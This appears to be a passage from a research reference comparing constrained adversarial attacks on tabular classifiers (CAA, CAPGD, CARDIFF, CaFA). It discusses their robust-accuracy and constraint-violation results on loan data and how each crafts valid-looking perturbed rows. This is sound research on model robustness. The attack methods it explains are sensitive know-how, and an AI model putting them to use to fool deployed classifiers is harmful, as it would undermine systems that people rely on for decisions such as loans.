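Adding a new attack to CAA cannot raise robust accuracy, because a row must then survive every attack. The fragile networks already have low robust accuracy on phishing URLs and loans, so a stronger attack would mostly lower STG's. On loans, STG would lose first place only if the attack flipped about 85% of the rows STG still gets right, even if it flipped none of TabTransformer's. On the hospital data, flipping about 5% of STG's surviving rows would be enough if RLN lost none (both figures are this reference's arithmetic).

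Dogoulis, Bernier and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories*, offer one candidate, called CARDIFF. It alternates PGD steps with a diffusion model that moves the row back towards realistic data. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples step by step. After each of these steps, CARDIFF also moves the row in the direction that most quickly reduces the total violation of the rules:

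$$x_{t-1}=x'_{t-1}-\gamma_t\,\frac{\nabla\Phi(x'_{t-1})}{\|\nabla\Phi(x'_{t-1})\|_2},\qquad \Phi(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{6}c_r(x)^2 .$$

Here $x'_{t-1}$ is the row after the noise-removal step, $\gamma_t$ is the step size, and $c_r(x)$ is the amount by which the row breaks loan rule $r$. $\Phi$ is a violation score in this formula, not the normal distribution. The team tested CARDIFF on TabularBench's loan data:

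| Attack | Robust accuracy | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.6% | 29.9 |
| CPGD | 51.4% | 14.3 |
| CAPGD | 30.8% | 157.8 |
| CARDIFF | 39.8% | 1.8 |

CARDIFF violates the constraints much less than CAPGD, but CAPGD fools the network more often. These robust accuracies probably count invalid rows as successful attacks, because PGD lowers them, whereas the unconstrained attack in TabularBench doesn't lower the score. CARDIFF's average violation is also above zero, so a strict validity check might reject many of its rows.

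CAPGD's violation of 157.8 is surprising because its rows satisfied every loan equation in the 2023 tests. Dogoulis and colleagues may have used different settings or measured violations on another scale. The score squares each error, so a single instalment that is wrong by about 12.6 would produce 157.8.

The experiment can't change the ranking of the five architectures because it covers only one network, whose architecture the main text doesn't name, and leaves out MOEVA and the full CAA. CARDIFF would be most informative on the botnet data, where CAPGD flipped no predictions, probably because of the rules. If CARDIFF broke TabTransformer but not STG, it would reveal a difference between the two networks that CAA doesn't. However, it needs rules with smooth gradients, so the "if $a>0$ then $b>0$" rules for phishing URLs would need a smooth approximation. It also relies on PGD, so gradient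 masking could still stop it.

CaFA, another candidate, mines denial constraints, which are rules that certain combinations of values can't occur, such as a hostname longer than its URL. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, CaFA first alters the row with TabPGD, which treats each feature according to its type. If the altered row breaks a mined rule, CaFA adjusts some of its features to make it valid, using a SAT solver, a program that looks for values meeting a set of logical conditions.

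*CaFA* reports that its attack achieves more valid successes than PGD, CPGD and MOEVA on three datasets, while changing the rows less. MOEVA is one of the two attacks that make up CAA, so CaFA might cause misclassifications that CAA misses. But CaFA enforces rules it mines from the data, which may differ from TabularBench's handwritten ones. A fair comparison would run both attacks on all five networks, check every altered row against the same rules, and count the rows that each network classifies correctly under CAA but misclassifies under CaFA.
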